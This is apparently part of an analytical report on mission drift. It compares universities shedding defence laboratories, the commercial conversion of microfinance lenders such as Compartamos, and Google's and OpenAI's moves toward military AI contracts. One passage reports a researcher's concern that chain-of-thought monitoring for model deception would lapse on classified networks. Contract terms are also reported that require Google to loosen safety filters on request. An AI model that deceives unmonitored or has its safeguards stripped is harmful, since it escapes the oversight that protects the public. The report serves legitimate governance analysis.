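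The end of the Cold War shrank the laboratory far more than its separation from MIT did. Its staff had fallen to 1,104 by 1995, as the Trident II programme wound down and the defence budget declined.

Stanford effectively banned classified research on campus in April 1969, and one of its electronics laboratories closed. Twenty-five of the staff moved to SRI and took $800,000 in contracts with them, and six others started their own businesses.

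### What the universities lost and kept

MIT's finances held up well at first. Its *Report of the President* (1972) records that MIT broke even in 1970–71, the year after the decision, and that private gifts doubled to $39.6 million, mainly because of three bequests. But the accounts still included the Draper Laboratory, so this result does not measure what MIT lost when the laboratory left.

First-year applications fell by about 20% for the class entering in 1971. The dispute may have put some people off, but tuition had just risen by 16% and a weak economy had reduced the number of jobs for graduates. The average test scores of the students who enrolled hardly changed.

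Stanford had more trouble with its donors. Hundreds of engineering alumni wrote to the university after the campus protests, and most wanted it to be harder on the students. Its president, Kenneth Pitzer, resigned in June 1970, which Leslie blames on conservatives who threatened to withhold financial support. The donors objected mainly to disorder, so we can't tell how they would have reacted to a separation without protests.

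Protests against the Draper Laboratory continued after it left MIT. A group called Ailanthus demonstrated there for years, and in 1983 Cambridge voters rejected, by 60% to 40%, a proposal to make the city a nuclear-free zone, which would have threatened the laboratory's work. MIT's president, Paul Gray, publicly opposed the proposal, so MIT still supported the laboratory politically ten years after parting with it.

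MIT also kept many of the laboratory's academic benefits. Over the next 25 years, 725 of its graduate students completed degrees as Draper Fellows, doing their thesis research at the laboratory. In 2002 the faculty committee recommended that MIT keep classified research off campus but strengthen its relationship with Draper, partly so that professors could do classified work there. This arrangement protected open research on campus, one of the moderates' main aims, but did not address objections to the weapons themselves.

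Military work remained a large part of MIT too. A committee that Gray set up in 1986 found that the government's missile defence programme paid for a major fraction of Lincoln's work, according to MIT News. The Harvard Crimson's *150 Protest Military Research at MIT* reported that about 150 people demonstrated against the university's military research in 1986 and that most students seemed to ignore them. MIT no longer faced protests on the scale of 1969, even though it had kept a laboratory that did a great deal of defence work. The end of the Vietnam War probably did more to calm the campus than giving up the other laboratory did.

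### Whether separation removed a real restraint

Critics can argue that MIT protected its reputation and gave up the only control that might have limited the laboratory's weapons work. The delay to the Trident proposal supports this argument, as does the laboratory's own history, which lists easier decisions "without the involvement of the Institute hierarchy" among the benefits of independence.

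MIT gave up the laboratory just as its restraint on the work began to have an effect. By early 1970 it had a written rule, a committee that read every proposal and at least one important contract on hold. The usual reply that MIT had little control to lose is accurate only for the years before 1969, when it let the laboratory choose its projects and took no action on its own committees' warnings.

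Even if MIT had kept the laboratory, it might not have stopped the Trident missile. The Navy had relied on Draper's engineers for every generation of submarine missile guidance since 1957, so a refusal would probably have caused delay. But most of those engineers wanted to do the work, and they could have moved to a contractor, as some of Stanford's researchers moved to SRI. MIT could probably have kept its name and buildings out of Trident, but it had much less power over whether the Navy got the guidance system.

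A frontier lab that moved its military business into a separate company might keep more control over it than MIT kept over Draper. Draper's engineers could continue their work without the university, but a company set up to sell an AI model to the military would need the parent's model and updates. The parent could set conditions or cut off supply. It would also remain responsible for what it supplied, so the separation would distance it from the work less than MIT's did.

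The majority of Stanford's committee had proposed selling its laboratory with binding limits, but neither university tried this. A buyer might have refused such terms, and outsiders would have struggled to check classified work. Still, outsiders had learned something about that work while the laboratories belonged to the universities. Students at Stanford published details of SRI's chemical weapons research, apparently with help from inside, and MIT's panel examined individual projects, including Poseidon. After separation, neither university had a committee with the right to ask what its former laboratory was building.

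## Lenders to the poor that took commercial capital

Microfinance lenders make small loans to people whom ordinary banks turn away. They are a useful test of whether an organisation keeps its purpose once it depends on commercial money, though they have nothing to do with weapons. Many began as charities and later became companies so that they could grow. Researchers can look for mission drift across hundreds of lenders because there are figures on their loans, interest rates and customers from before and after the change.

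Charities that lent to the poor became commercial lenders for a reason similar to the one frontier labs have for taking commercial money. A charity has no shares to sell and in most countries can't accept deposits, so it grows only as fast as donors allow, and a small lender helps few people. The Bolivian charity PRODEM became a bank, BancoSol, in 1992, and many others followed. The most disputed conversion was that of Compartamos in Mexico.

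### Compartamos as a charity and a company

NextBillion's *Compartamos* (2007) traces the lender Compartamos, whose name means "let's share", to a charity that gave away food and clothing. José Ignacio Ávalos Hernández, a devout Catholic, ran the charity and turned it into a lender in 1990. The borrowers, mostly women, met every week in groups of 12 or more, and if one fell behind, the others had to make up the difference.

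CGAP, a group of aid donors that had given Compartamos $2 million, published the fullest account of Compartamos's finances (CGAP 2007). The charity received $4.3 million in grants and very cheap loans during its first ten years, and by 2000 it had about 60,000 borrowers. It and other investors then set up a for-profit finance company, for which the shareholders paid about $6 million in all. The company later raised about $70 million from bonds and $65 million from Mexican banks and other commercial lenders. Development agencies and socially minded investors lent it at least another $45 million, generally at market rates.

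The number of Compartamos borrowers grew by 24% a year between 1996 and 2000, then by 46% a year over the next six years, reaching 616,528 in 2006. If growth had stayed at 24%, it would have had about 233,000 borrowers that year, some 380,000 fewer. The difference is large, though not all of it was due to the conversion, since a charity might also have grown faster as microfinance became fashionable.

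In 2005 Compartamos earned interest equal to 86.3% of its average loan portfolio, compared with a median of 30.9% for microfinance lenders worldwide. Mexican sales tax raised the cost to borrowers above 100% a year.

Much of this was unavoidable, because a loan officer spends about as much time on a small loan as on a large one. The Star Tribune put the cost of serving each client at around $152 a year, on an average loan of $450, so Compartamos needed interest of about 34% just to cover its running costs. It also had to pay tax, repay its own lenders and cover bad debts. Profit came to 23.6% of the loan portfolio, or a little over a quarter of the company's income.

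CGAP calculated that Compartamos could have charged 68% interest instead of 86% if it had accepted the 15% return on shareholders' money that was normal for Mexican banks. That would have saved a borrower with the average 2006 balance of $440 about $79 a year.

Compartamos was still a charity when it raised its interest rate above 100% during Mexico's inflation crisis of 1995. Inflation later fell, but the managers kept the rate high to pay for expansion, and they had little direct competition to force it down. Another Mexican microlender, FINCA, reported a yield of 89% in 2005, so commercial ownership can't fully explain Compartamos's rates.

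The conversion changed who could benefit from the profit. A charity that overcharges today's borrowers has to spend the surplus on future borrowers or other good causes. CGAP considered that defensible. After 2000, private shareholders owned about a third of the company, so part of every surplus belonged to them, even if the company reinvested it.

### The share sale of April 2007

On April 20, 2007, the owners sold about 30% of their shares on the stock market. Investors asked for 13 times as many shares as were available, and the price rose by 22% on the first day. Most of the buyers were ordinary international funds, not investors with a social aim.

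The sale raised about $450 million and valued the bank at more than $1.5 billion. The original investors had earned roughly 100% a year, compounded over eight years. The bank received none of the money because all the shares sold came from existing owners.

| Seller | Share of the bank before the sale | Proceeds, according to CGAP |
|---|---|---|
| Compartamos charity | 39.2% | over $100 million |
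| ACCION, a US nonprofit that supports microlenders | 18.1% | about $135 million |
| International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank | 10.6% | $40 million |
| Directors, managers and other private investors | 32.2% | over $150 million |

About five eighths of the money went to organisations with a public purpose. The Compartamos charity planned to spend its part on health and nutrition for poor Mexicans. The private owners still held shares worth about $300 million at the sale price. CGAP found that the early grants had not enriched these owners, because the two nonprofits had used grant money to buy shares and had kept the gains.

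The sale can't have been necessary for Compartamos's earlier growth, and it brought in no money for later growth. MFTransparency's *What do IPOs bring to microfinance* argues that the bank could have borrowed more or brought in new private shareholders, many of whom were waiting to invest. CGAP largely agrees. The bank owed only $1.35 for each dollar of its own capital in 2006, and socially minded funds had been competing since 2000 to invest in the best microlenders. Bringing in new shareholders would have reduced the existing owners' stakes and control, and CGAP asks whether anyone weighed that loss against lower rates for borrowers.

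Compartamos preferred ordinary investors because it wanted Mexican banks to see lending to the poor as a real business, which would attract private money. Competitors did arrive, including Finsol, which had 175,000 clients and was luring away borrowers and branch staff. But Finsol charged almost as much as Compartamos, with a yield of 81% in 2006.

### Yunus's criticism and the bank's defence

The best-known critic was Muhammad Yunus, the Bangladeshi economist who founded Grameen Bank and shared the 2006 Nobel Peace Prize with it. In an interview that NextBillion's *Online Extra* (2007) reproduces, he said of Compartamos, "Their priorities are screwed up." Yunus had started Grameen partly to free poor people from moneylenders, but in 2011, when many Indian borrowers were defaulting, he wrote in *Sacrificing Microcredit for Megaprofits* that microcredit had produced loan sharks of its own.

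The chief executives of Compartamos, Carlos Danel and Carlos Labarthe, believed that only the prospect of profit would persuade enough people to lend to the poor. They could point to 700,000 borrowers, 88% of whom came back for another loan, according to the World Bank's *Muhammad Yunus challenges Compartamos bank*. Yunus replied that poor people's willingness to pay high interest did not justify charging it.

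Repeat borrowing shows that clients preferred these loans to their other choices, which often cost more. It is weaker evidence that the loans made them better off or that the price was fair, since people also return to a lender when they have nowhere else to borrow. Six later randomised trials of microcredit in different countries found little effect on poverty in the short to medium term, less than either camp had hoped, so counting borrowers overstates how much good a lender does.

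Lewis (2007), in *What Would Leland Stanford Do?*, attacked the argument from growth more directly. Lewis, who ran a fund that backed microlenders, accepted that interest has to cover a lender's costs, but he objected to charging borrowers extra to reward investors who said they wanted to help the poor. He also doubted that competition would soon bring rates down, because rates had stayed high in some countries with many microlenders.

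Rates at Compartamos fell somewhat. Its yield was 72.8% in 2009, according to the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank. That was still above the 68% that CGAP had thought possible with an ordinary bank's profits four years earlier.

Compartamos gained a good reputation with investors and lost much of its standing among people who saw microfinance as a way to fight poverty. Populist politicians in several countries were already attacking high interest rates on small loans, and CGAP also worried that the publicity about Compartamos could turn them against lenders whose rates only covered their costs.

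### Larger samples

One famous bank can't show what usually happens. *Microfinance mission drift?* (Mersland and Strøm, 2010) used outside rating agencies' reports on 379 lenders in 74 countries from 1998 to 2008. Its main measure was the average loan, adjusted for purchasing power, because poorer people generally borrow less. The average loan was 2.2% smaller in 2007 than in 1999, although average income in developing countries nearly doubled between 1998 and 2008. Lenders had not moved towards individual loans or city customers either.

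They found no evidence of drift in the industry as a whole, but the share of lenders in their data with a policy of favouring women fell by 35% between 2001 and 2007. The agencies rated different lenders in different years, so the fall may reflect a change in the sample.

Mersland and Strøm also examined how the average loan changed with profit and cost at the same lender over time. When profit per borrower rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the figures vary), the average loan rose by 0.54 standard deviations, compared with 0.85 when cost per borrower rose by one standard deviation. The link with profit was only weakly significant, while the evidence for the link with cost was stronger. High costs may therefore put a lender under more pressure to leave poor customers than greedy owners do.

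Most lenders in the sample supplied only about four years of data, a short time for detecting a slow change. The sample also mixed charities with companies, so it can't isolate the effect of commercial ownership.

*From NGOs to banks* (D'Espallier, Goedecke and colleagues, 2016) studied 66 lenders that had converted from charities into shareholder-owned companies. It used each lender's record before conversion to predict its later results, allowing for its size, its age and national income, and compared the predictions with actual results over the next seven years. Average interest yields fell from 39.5% to 33.6%, and the paper attributed 3.9 percentage points of that fall to the conversion. Operating costs fell by about nine percentage points, and it attributed 1.1 points of that fall to the conversion.

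The fall in interest rates is the best evidence against the view that commercial capital always makes lenders exploit the poor, although it is not quite secure. The conversion lowered yields by 3.8 to 7.1 points in five of the researchers' six alternative models, but the effect almost vanished in the sixth.

The average loan in the same sample rose from $566 before conversion to $1,368 afterwards. Relative to national income per person, the rise was smaller, from 17% to 29%. These before-and-after figures include any growth that would have happened without the conversion. D'Espallier and colleagues also review three earlier studies that compared converted lenders with unconverted ones. All three found larger loans at the converted lenders, and two found a smaller share of women among their customers.

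The two results may be connected. Large loans cost less per dollar to administer than small ones, so a lender that moves to richer customers can cut its average rate without charging the poor less. The averages don't show whether the original customers got the lower rates.

### Why a larger loan may not mean drift

A lender can also raise its average loan size without dropping any poor borrowers. Suppose it has 1,000 poor borrowers who owe $150 each. It takes on 200 more like them and 500 better-off borrowers who owe $900 each. The average loan rises from $150 to about $371, although the lender now serves more poor people. Its poorest borrowers may still suffer if staff give the new customers more attention, but average loan size doesn't measure that either.

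The average loan can also grow because the lender changes its rules. At Compartamos it rose from $127 in 1999 to $440 in 2006, which some critics took as proof of drift. CGAP explains that the bank had decided its limit on first loans was needlessly low. When it offered a range of sizes, almost all its clients immediately chose the largest, so the earlier average had reflected the bank's caution more than its clients' poverty. CGAP's *What's the Impact of Loan Size in Microfinance?* makes the same point about first loans in general, since lenders keep loans small until a borrower has a good record.

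Roy Mersland, who worked on both statistical studies, gave the Stanford Social Innovation Review two possible explanations for the larger loans after conversion. The lender may have moved to wealthier customers, or better funding may have let it lend existing customers as much as they needed. Researchers would have to follow individual borrowers or measure the poverty of new ones to tell which explanation was right. CGAP suggested checking whether a lender's branches had moved to richer neighbourhoods.

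Measuring drift by loan size also misses the main complaint about Compartamos, which was that it profited from poor borrowers. In 2005 its average loan was 5.4% of national income per person, against a median of 43.5% for lenders worldwide, so by that measure it was unusually faithful to the poor.

### Who pays, who governs and what they measure

To explain why some organisations drift from their missions and others don't, Alnoor Ebrahim, Julie Battilana and Johanna Mair in 2014 distinguished social enterprises whose customers are the people they mean to help from those that sell to one group in order to help another. Microlenders belong to the first type. They risk charging too much or seeking out customers who can pay more. The second type may neglect the people it exists to help, because they bring in no money and can't protest by buying elsewhere.

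Compartamos's customers could in principle leave, but most had few other lenders to go to. The main restraint should have come from its owners. Before the share sale, the charity, ACCION and the International Finance Corporation together held 67.9% of the shares, and all three were supposed to put development before profit. CGAP found their failure to insist on better terms for borrowers more troubling than almost anything else in the company's history.

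The two nonprofits' own gains may help explain it. A high share price gave them $235 million or more for good causes, so each could believe that profit served its mission. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no such stake, but they could still be too passive, or come to accept the managers' view that growth and the mission are the same thing.

Ebrahim and his co-authors put much of the responsibility on boards, which must watch social results as closely as financial ones. This is hard when the financial results arrive every quarter and the social results are uncertain. A board that sees only borrower numbers and profits will probably conclude that a lender like Compartamos is doing very well. It also needs to know what borrowers pay, who has left and whether the loans have helped.

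CGAP admitted that its 1996 grant had set no conditions on future interest rates or profits. It had trusted the founders' motives and expected competition to limit both. It still thought conditions would probably have been inappropriate or impractical. Imposing them became far harder after the share sale, because the new shareholders had paid 27.1 times the bank's annual profit, compared with an average of 19.3 on the Mexican stock exchange, and could earn a decent return only if profits kept rising. CGAP dated the conflict between social and commercial aims to the arrival of profit-seeking investors in 2000, seven years before the sale.

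Matthew Grimes, Trenton Williams and Eric Zhao argued in 2019 that drift depends partly on how audiences see an organisation, and that an organisation may have to change what it does to keep serving its purpose. Raising the limit on first loans looks like adaptation rather than drift, because clients wanted larger loans and kept repaying them. Keeping rates far above costs is harder to defend as adaptation, because the company had cheaper ways to pay for growth. The company earned more in both cases, so profit alone doesn't separate adaptation from drift. It helps to ask whether the organisation can name the people who benefit from a change, and whether it would reverse the change if they didn't benefit.

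### Applying the evidence to AI labs

The microfinance studies give some support to the labs' claim that an organisation can take commercial money and stay useful to the people it set out to help. Converted lenders reached more borrowers and, on average, charged less. But the studies cover investors and ordinary customers, so they are a better guide to pressure from investors than from military buyers. A shareholder in a microlender wants a return and rarely minds how the lender earns it, whereas a defence ministry wants a particular capability and may object to limits on its use.

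A lab also resembles the second type of social enterprise more than the first. Its customers pay for a capable model, while the people it promises to protect from catastrophe include billions who buy nothing from it. Those non-customers can't switch to a safer lab the way a borrower can sometimes switch to a cheaper lender. Customers may even prefer a model with fewer safeguards.

Microfinance researchers had figures for hundreds of lenders and still couldn't settle whether larger loans meant mission drift. AI safety has no agreed measure, even one as crude as average loan size, and the published grades of labs partly reward disclosure. A failure to demonstrate drift at an AI lab is therefore weak evidence that none has happened.

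The sums are also far larger for AI labs, with Anthropic alone having raised more than 300 times what the owners of Compartamos received in 2007. Mersland and Strøm's results suggest that costs push microlenders away from their purpose even more than the desire for profit does. If the same is true of labs, their spending on compute makes them vulnerable. A microlender with high costs can stop growing and still serve its borrowers, but a lab that stops growing soon loses its place at the frontier.

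## Google and military AI, 2018 to 2026

In 2018 Google gave up a small Pentagon contract after its staff protested, and it promised not to build AI for weapons. By 2026 it had dropped that promise and agreed to supply its Gemini models to the Pentagon's classified networks. Staff protested again, with much less effect. High costs can't explain the change, because Google's advertising business could pay for frontier AI research without any military income.

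### Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. It wanted software that could pick out vehicles, people and buildings in the footage. Google joined as a subcontractor and helped train the image-recognition models. Google said the software only flagged images for people to review, but critics objected that the results could guide strikes. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) describes the video analysis as part of the military's targeting work.

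Google's managers told staff the Maven contract was worth $9 million. Leaked company emails gave a figure of at least $15 million and included a forecast that it would grow to $250 million a year. Even $250 million a year would have been less than 0.2% of Alphabet's 2018 revenue of about $137 billion. The emails also linked Maven to bigger cloud contracts that Google hoped to win.

More than 4,000 employees, some of them senior engineers, signed a letter demanding that Google end the Maven contract, according to Truthout's *Google Employees Resign Over Artificial Intelligence Contract With Department of Defense*. About a dozen resigned. Fortune (2018) reported that tech workers had also started a petition aimed at Google, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon. Nine engineers refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that physically separates sensitive data from other networks and that Google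 needed for secret government contracts. On June 1, 2018, the head of Google Cloud, Diane Greene, told staff that Google would not renew the Maven contract when it expired in 2019.

A week later Google published its AI principles, which listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose was "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google also said it would keep working with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

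In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles. It also lacked some of the security certifications the contract required, so it probably gave up less than that figure suggests.

After Google left Maven, Palantir, a data-analysis company with a large defence business, took over much of the work. Its Maven Smart System combines drone video, satellite images and other intelligence on one screen, where officers can find and choose targets. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the limit on Palantir's five-year contract to about $1.3 billion, or roughly $260 million a year, which is close to the figure predicted in the leaked Google emails. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary told military leaders that Maven would become a "programme of record", which gives it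 a lasting place in the budget.

By refusing, Google therefore gave up a business that became valuable, and the Pentagon got its system anyway. Nobody outside the programme can say how long the change of supplier delayed the system.

### The return through cloud computing

Google returned to defence work by selling computing services. In 2021 it and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal to build data centres in Israel and store data for the country's public bodies. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the contract barred both companies from shutting down their services or denying them to particular parts of the government. Google had therefore given up its strongest means of enforcing limits on how its services were used.

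Google has said that Nimbus is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military work involving weapons or intelligence. But *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) describes it as supplying advanced AI tools to Israel's military and leading weapons manufacturers. The contract left Google little power to prevent such uses, even if it never intended them.

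In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle to share cloud work worth up to $9 billion. The deal did not clearly break Google's 2018 principles, which banned AI for weapons but did not stop the company from selling computing power to militaries. Many employees had probably understood the principles more broadly than Google wrote them.

Protesters against Nimbus occupied Google offices in New York and California in April 2024, and police arrested nine of them. Google dismissed 28 employees within days, and about 50 in total by the organisers' count, saying they had disrupted colleagues' work. The dismissals gave other employees a reason to be careful, though they don't show that Google punished dissent as such, because occupying an office goes well beyond signing a letter.

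### New principles and a classified contract

On February 4, 2025, Google published revised principles without the list of banned applications. In a joint post, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together. Google would go ahead with projects where it judged that the likely benefits substantially outweighed the foreseeable risks, and it promised human oversight and respect for international law and human rights.

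Hassabis later told staff that the principles had not changed. Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned from Google DeepMind in 2026, disputes this in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). He argues that a principle is a commitment made in advance, so that a person can't talk himself out of it when the benefits look large. His objection holds for outsiders, who can check whether a company has broken a published ban but not how it privately weighs benefits and risks. Google had deleted a specific promise and so made it possible to serve a paying customer, the kind of change that most clearly suggests mission drift.

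In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Biddle (2026) obtained the paperwork through a lawsuit. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* shows that the companies agreed to build prototypes to improve "military advantage" and decision-making, with uses from logistics to "warfighting". In April 2026 Google amended its contract to put Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* in Tom's Hardware.

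The Jerusalem Post carried a Reuters summary of the reported terms, which Reuters could not verify. The reported terms include limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons but give Google no right to "control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". They also require Google to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

| | 2018 principles | 2025 principles | Classified contract of 2026, as reported |
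|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No AI for weapons mainly meant to injure people | No specific ban | "Should not" be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight |
| Surveillance | None that violates international norms | No specific ban | "Should not" be used for domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight |
| Who judges a use | Google, against a published list | Google, by weighing benefits and risks | The government, if the use is lawful |

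Legal experts told Nolan that the words "should not" place no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, concluded that if a safeguard in the model blocked a lawful use, Google would have to remove it. OpenAI says its own contract leaves it "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

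Google's internal review could still stop some projects. In February 2026, after an ethics review, the company left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. The purpose of that contest was obvious to reviewers, but a general model on a classified network has thousands of possible uses, and officers don't have to tell Google which of them they pursue. The review may therefore be less effective for general-model contracts, even though those matter more.

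One Google researcher told Nolan that models like Gemini are still too large and slow to run inside a drone. He worried more that the terms would become normal before the military had systems that could run there.

Turner also sees a danger in the model itself. AI developers watch for deception partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Google's staff can't read that reasoning on an isolated military network, and Turner expects that by default nobody with the right training will read it. If he is right, the contract weakens a safety practice as well as a limit on how the model is used. The military could train its own monitors, and Turner hopes it will.

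### What became of DeepMind's limits

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI lab, in 2014. DeepMind's founders reportedly agreed to sell on the promise that Google would never use the lab's technology for military purposes, and Google also agreed to set up an ethics board. The terms remain secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the promise was legally binding. In 2018 the lab and its co-founders signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

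DeepMind's founders spent years trying to obtain a separate legal structure with a partly independent board. Google refused, and the talks ended in 2021. Two years later Google merged the lab with its other main AI research group to form Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini. Google Cloud sells Gemini to customers of every kind. After the merger, a promise about DeepMind's technology had no separate technology to apply to, so the limits lost their practical effect without Google having to announce that it was ending them.

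About 200 Google DeepMind staff wrote to the lab's leaders in May 2024. TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts* reports that they asked for a review of how military customers used the technology and for a new governance body. Google took no decisive action.

Turner tried a different approach in early 2026. He thought Google could ignore a hundred resignations from ordinary engineers but not the loss of one or two stars. He and some colleagues gathered about 250 signatures on a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed the 2018 weapons pledge. Turner also wrote a 25-page plan for a seven-person review body. The body could not have blocked a contract, but a yearly report to all AI staff would have listed any cases where Google's leaders overruled it. Hassabis passed the plan to senior policy staff. According to Turner, they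 had not given an assessment by the time Google signed.

Turner infers from the weak contract that Dean never threatened to leave, but Dean might instead have pressed hard in private and lost. Turner reports Hassabis's view that a governance board probably wouldn't do the right thing in a crisis, and that it is better to have trusted people involved in the decisions. Those people would face the same crisis, though, and would also have loyalties to colleagues and shares in the company. The reported terms contain no binding concession to the staff who objected, so this case gives little support to the claim that careful people gain influence by staying.

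Some staff then turned to unions. In May 2026 two British unions asked Google to recognise them as representing around 1,000 people at the London office, according to Fortune (2026). The company declined but agreed to talks through a public mediation body (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). The talks left staff feeling that managers weren't taking them seriously. On November 12 the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, which settles such disputes in Britain, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026). Google says it has acted in good faith throughout.

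The organisers want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, including work on technology for automated killing. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reports that the company considers this outside the scope of bargaining, which it would limit to matters such as hours and holiday pay. British law largely supports this position, because compulsory recognition covers only pay, hours and holidays. A strong union could still get the company to agree to bargain over more. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who belonged to the union campaign before she resigned in October, points out that AI models need constant maintenance and that a lab would struggle to withstand a strike.

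### Money, politics or conviction

Google did not need military revenue to stay at the frontier. Alphabet's revenue was just over $400 billion in 2025, so the full $200 million of the Pentagon's AI contract equals less than five hours of revenue. If the $9 billion cloud contract were split equally among its vendors, Google would receive about $400 million a year, less than 1% of Google Cloud's sales.

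Competition in cloud computing best explains Google's return to defence work between 2021 and 2022. Google was third in the market behind Amazon and Microsoft, both of which sold to the Pentagon. Security approvals for defence customers also help a cloud company sell to other parts of government. The return came before Donald Trump's second term, so pressure from that administration can't explain it.

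Politics better explains the terms of 2026. In January the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful use", and it declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused. Google had more to lose than Anthropic in some ways, because it held many government contracts and faced two Justice Department antitrust cases. Nolan notes that Google can argue that refusing would have carried serious legal and business risks. Turner made a similar argument inside Google in March, when senior managers were assuring him that the company would not sign. He correctly predicted that it would, which is some evidence for his explanation, though no public document shows why Google's leaders agreed.

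Google's leaders may also have acted partly out of conviction. After the April deal, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, wrote in a memo that the company had "proudly" worked with defence departments since its earliest days (Value the Markets' *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*). Hassabis may sincerely have come to believe that democracies need the technology. That belief is a reason to sell Gemini to the Pentagon, but not to give up every enforceable limit on its use. Google could have offered Gemini for some uses and withheld it for others, and still helped democracies defend themselves.

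Political permission is therefore a more plausible reason than money for a lab with a rich parent to do dual-use work. This is only partly reassuring, because wealth protects a company less from a government that can bar it from contracts or break it up than from a customer who threatens to stop paying.

### Why the second protest failed

More than 600 employees signed a letter in April 2026 asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified work. The signatories included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Google signed the deal within hours. The letter eventually collected about 1,000 names, or about 0.5% of Alphabet's staff of around 190,000. Almost 5% had signed the Maven letter in 2018.

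These percentages exaggerate the decline in concern. The Maven letter circulated for weeks while the contract was running. But Google never announced the 2026 negotiations to staff, and some employees didn't know about the deal or the later letter. That letter also came mainly from AI researchers, who are a small part of the workforce but hard to replace.

Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, gave Fortune two other reasons. Layoffs had made people more afraid for their jobs, and after 2018 Google closed many of the internal mailing lists and the internal social network that staff had used to organise. These can't be the whole explanation, because large petitions were still possible at Google, at least when jobs were at stake. ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026) reported that union leaders delivered a petition with 4,500 signatures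 in July 2026, asking for protection from layoffs.

The work had also changed. Maven needed engineers to adapt software for the Pentagon, so those who objected could refuse that task. Gemini is a general product that thousands of people improve for all its customers, so an engineer who makes it better at reading images can't withhold that improvement from the military alone.

Giving in to staff had also become much riskier for Google. In 2018 it lost a contract worth a few million dollars, and the government didn't punish it. By 2026, Anthropic's experience had just shown that a company that refused could face retaliation. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, so Google could say it was only following the industry. Staff pressure seems to restrain a company when the contract is small and the work depends on people who object, but much less when a government can retaliate.

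### Resignations and reputation

Few people have publicly left Google over the Pentagon deal. When Turner published his account, he knew of one other, René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security, who said that management had lost its moral compass. In October, Liguori and another research scientist, Andreas Kirsch, also left. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of Kirsch's BBC interview, reports him saying that Google seemed to know little about how the Pentagon used its AI. Google replied that it reviews all its public-sector contracts under its AI principles and protects staff from retaliation for raising concerns.

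Public resignations are a poor guide to how many people left over military work, because DeepMind's researchers had signed contracts that forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Liguori broke hers, and the company is now considering changing the clause. Steinhorn says the lab's personnel managers worry a good deal about losing staff. Google has published no figures on whether military work has made people leave or turn down jobs.

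Other departures could easily be mistaken for responses to Google's military work. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman, and Dean left along with several prominent researchers. Nolan (2026) blames the lab's troubles on stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout. Turner welcomed Dean's departure as consistent with his weapons pledge but acknowledged that nothing public connected it to the Pentagon.

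Liguori had worked on making electricity grids more efficient, in a team that looks for beneficial uses of AI. She told Breese that she came to think of the work as "building the nice face of the devil". Such projects are useful in themselves, but they also attract people to the lab who would never apply to an arms manufacturer.

There is no sign that Google has lost many customers over its defence work. Its deal attracted less attention than OpenAI's, which led some users to boycott ChatGPT. The effect on public trust is unknown, because Morning Consult polls Americans on whether they trust Gemini "to do the right thing", but not on what they think of Google's military work.

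Google's 2018 promise hurt its reputation among defence officials. The *New York Times* reported in March 2026 that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven when its staff protested. Their doubts grew when Dean and other Google researchers signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Seeing staff make Google give up a sale had reassured people who worried about military AI, but it gave the Pentagon reason to think Google might withdraw again.

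## OpenAI from a ban on military use to a classified contract

Between January 2024 and February 2026, OpenAI went from a written ban on military use to an agreement that lets the Pentagon use its models on classified networks "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI has no advertising business like Google's to pay for its research, so it had more reason to look for new customers, but its first Pentagon contract was tiny compared with its other income. OpenAI says it kept more technical control than its rivals, but it has published only parts of the contract.

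### From a ban to a $200 million ceiling

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activities with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The company then rewrote the policy without announcing the change. The new version still prohibited users from harming others, with "develop or use weapons" as an example, but no longer mentioned the military. A spokesman told The Intercept that OpenAI wanted a clearer policy and room for national security work that fitted its mission, such as cybersecurity tools for DARPA, a Pentagon research agency (*OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*, 2024).

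Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, thought the new wording would let OpenAI support military operations as long as the work didn't involve weapons in the narrow sense. Any sale to an army would have broken the old rule, but outsiders could tell whether a sale broke the new one only if they knew what the army did with the model.

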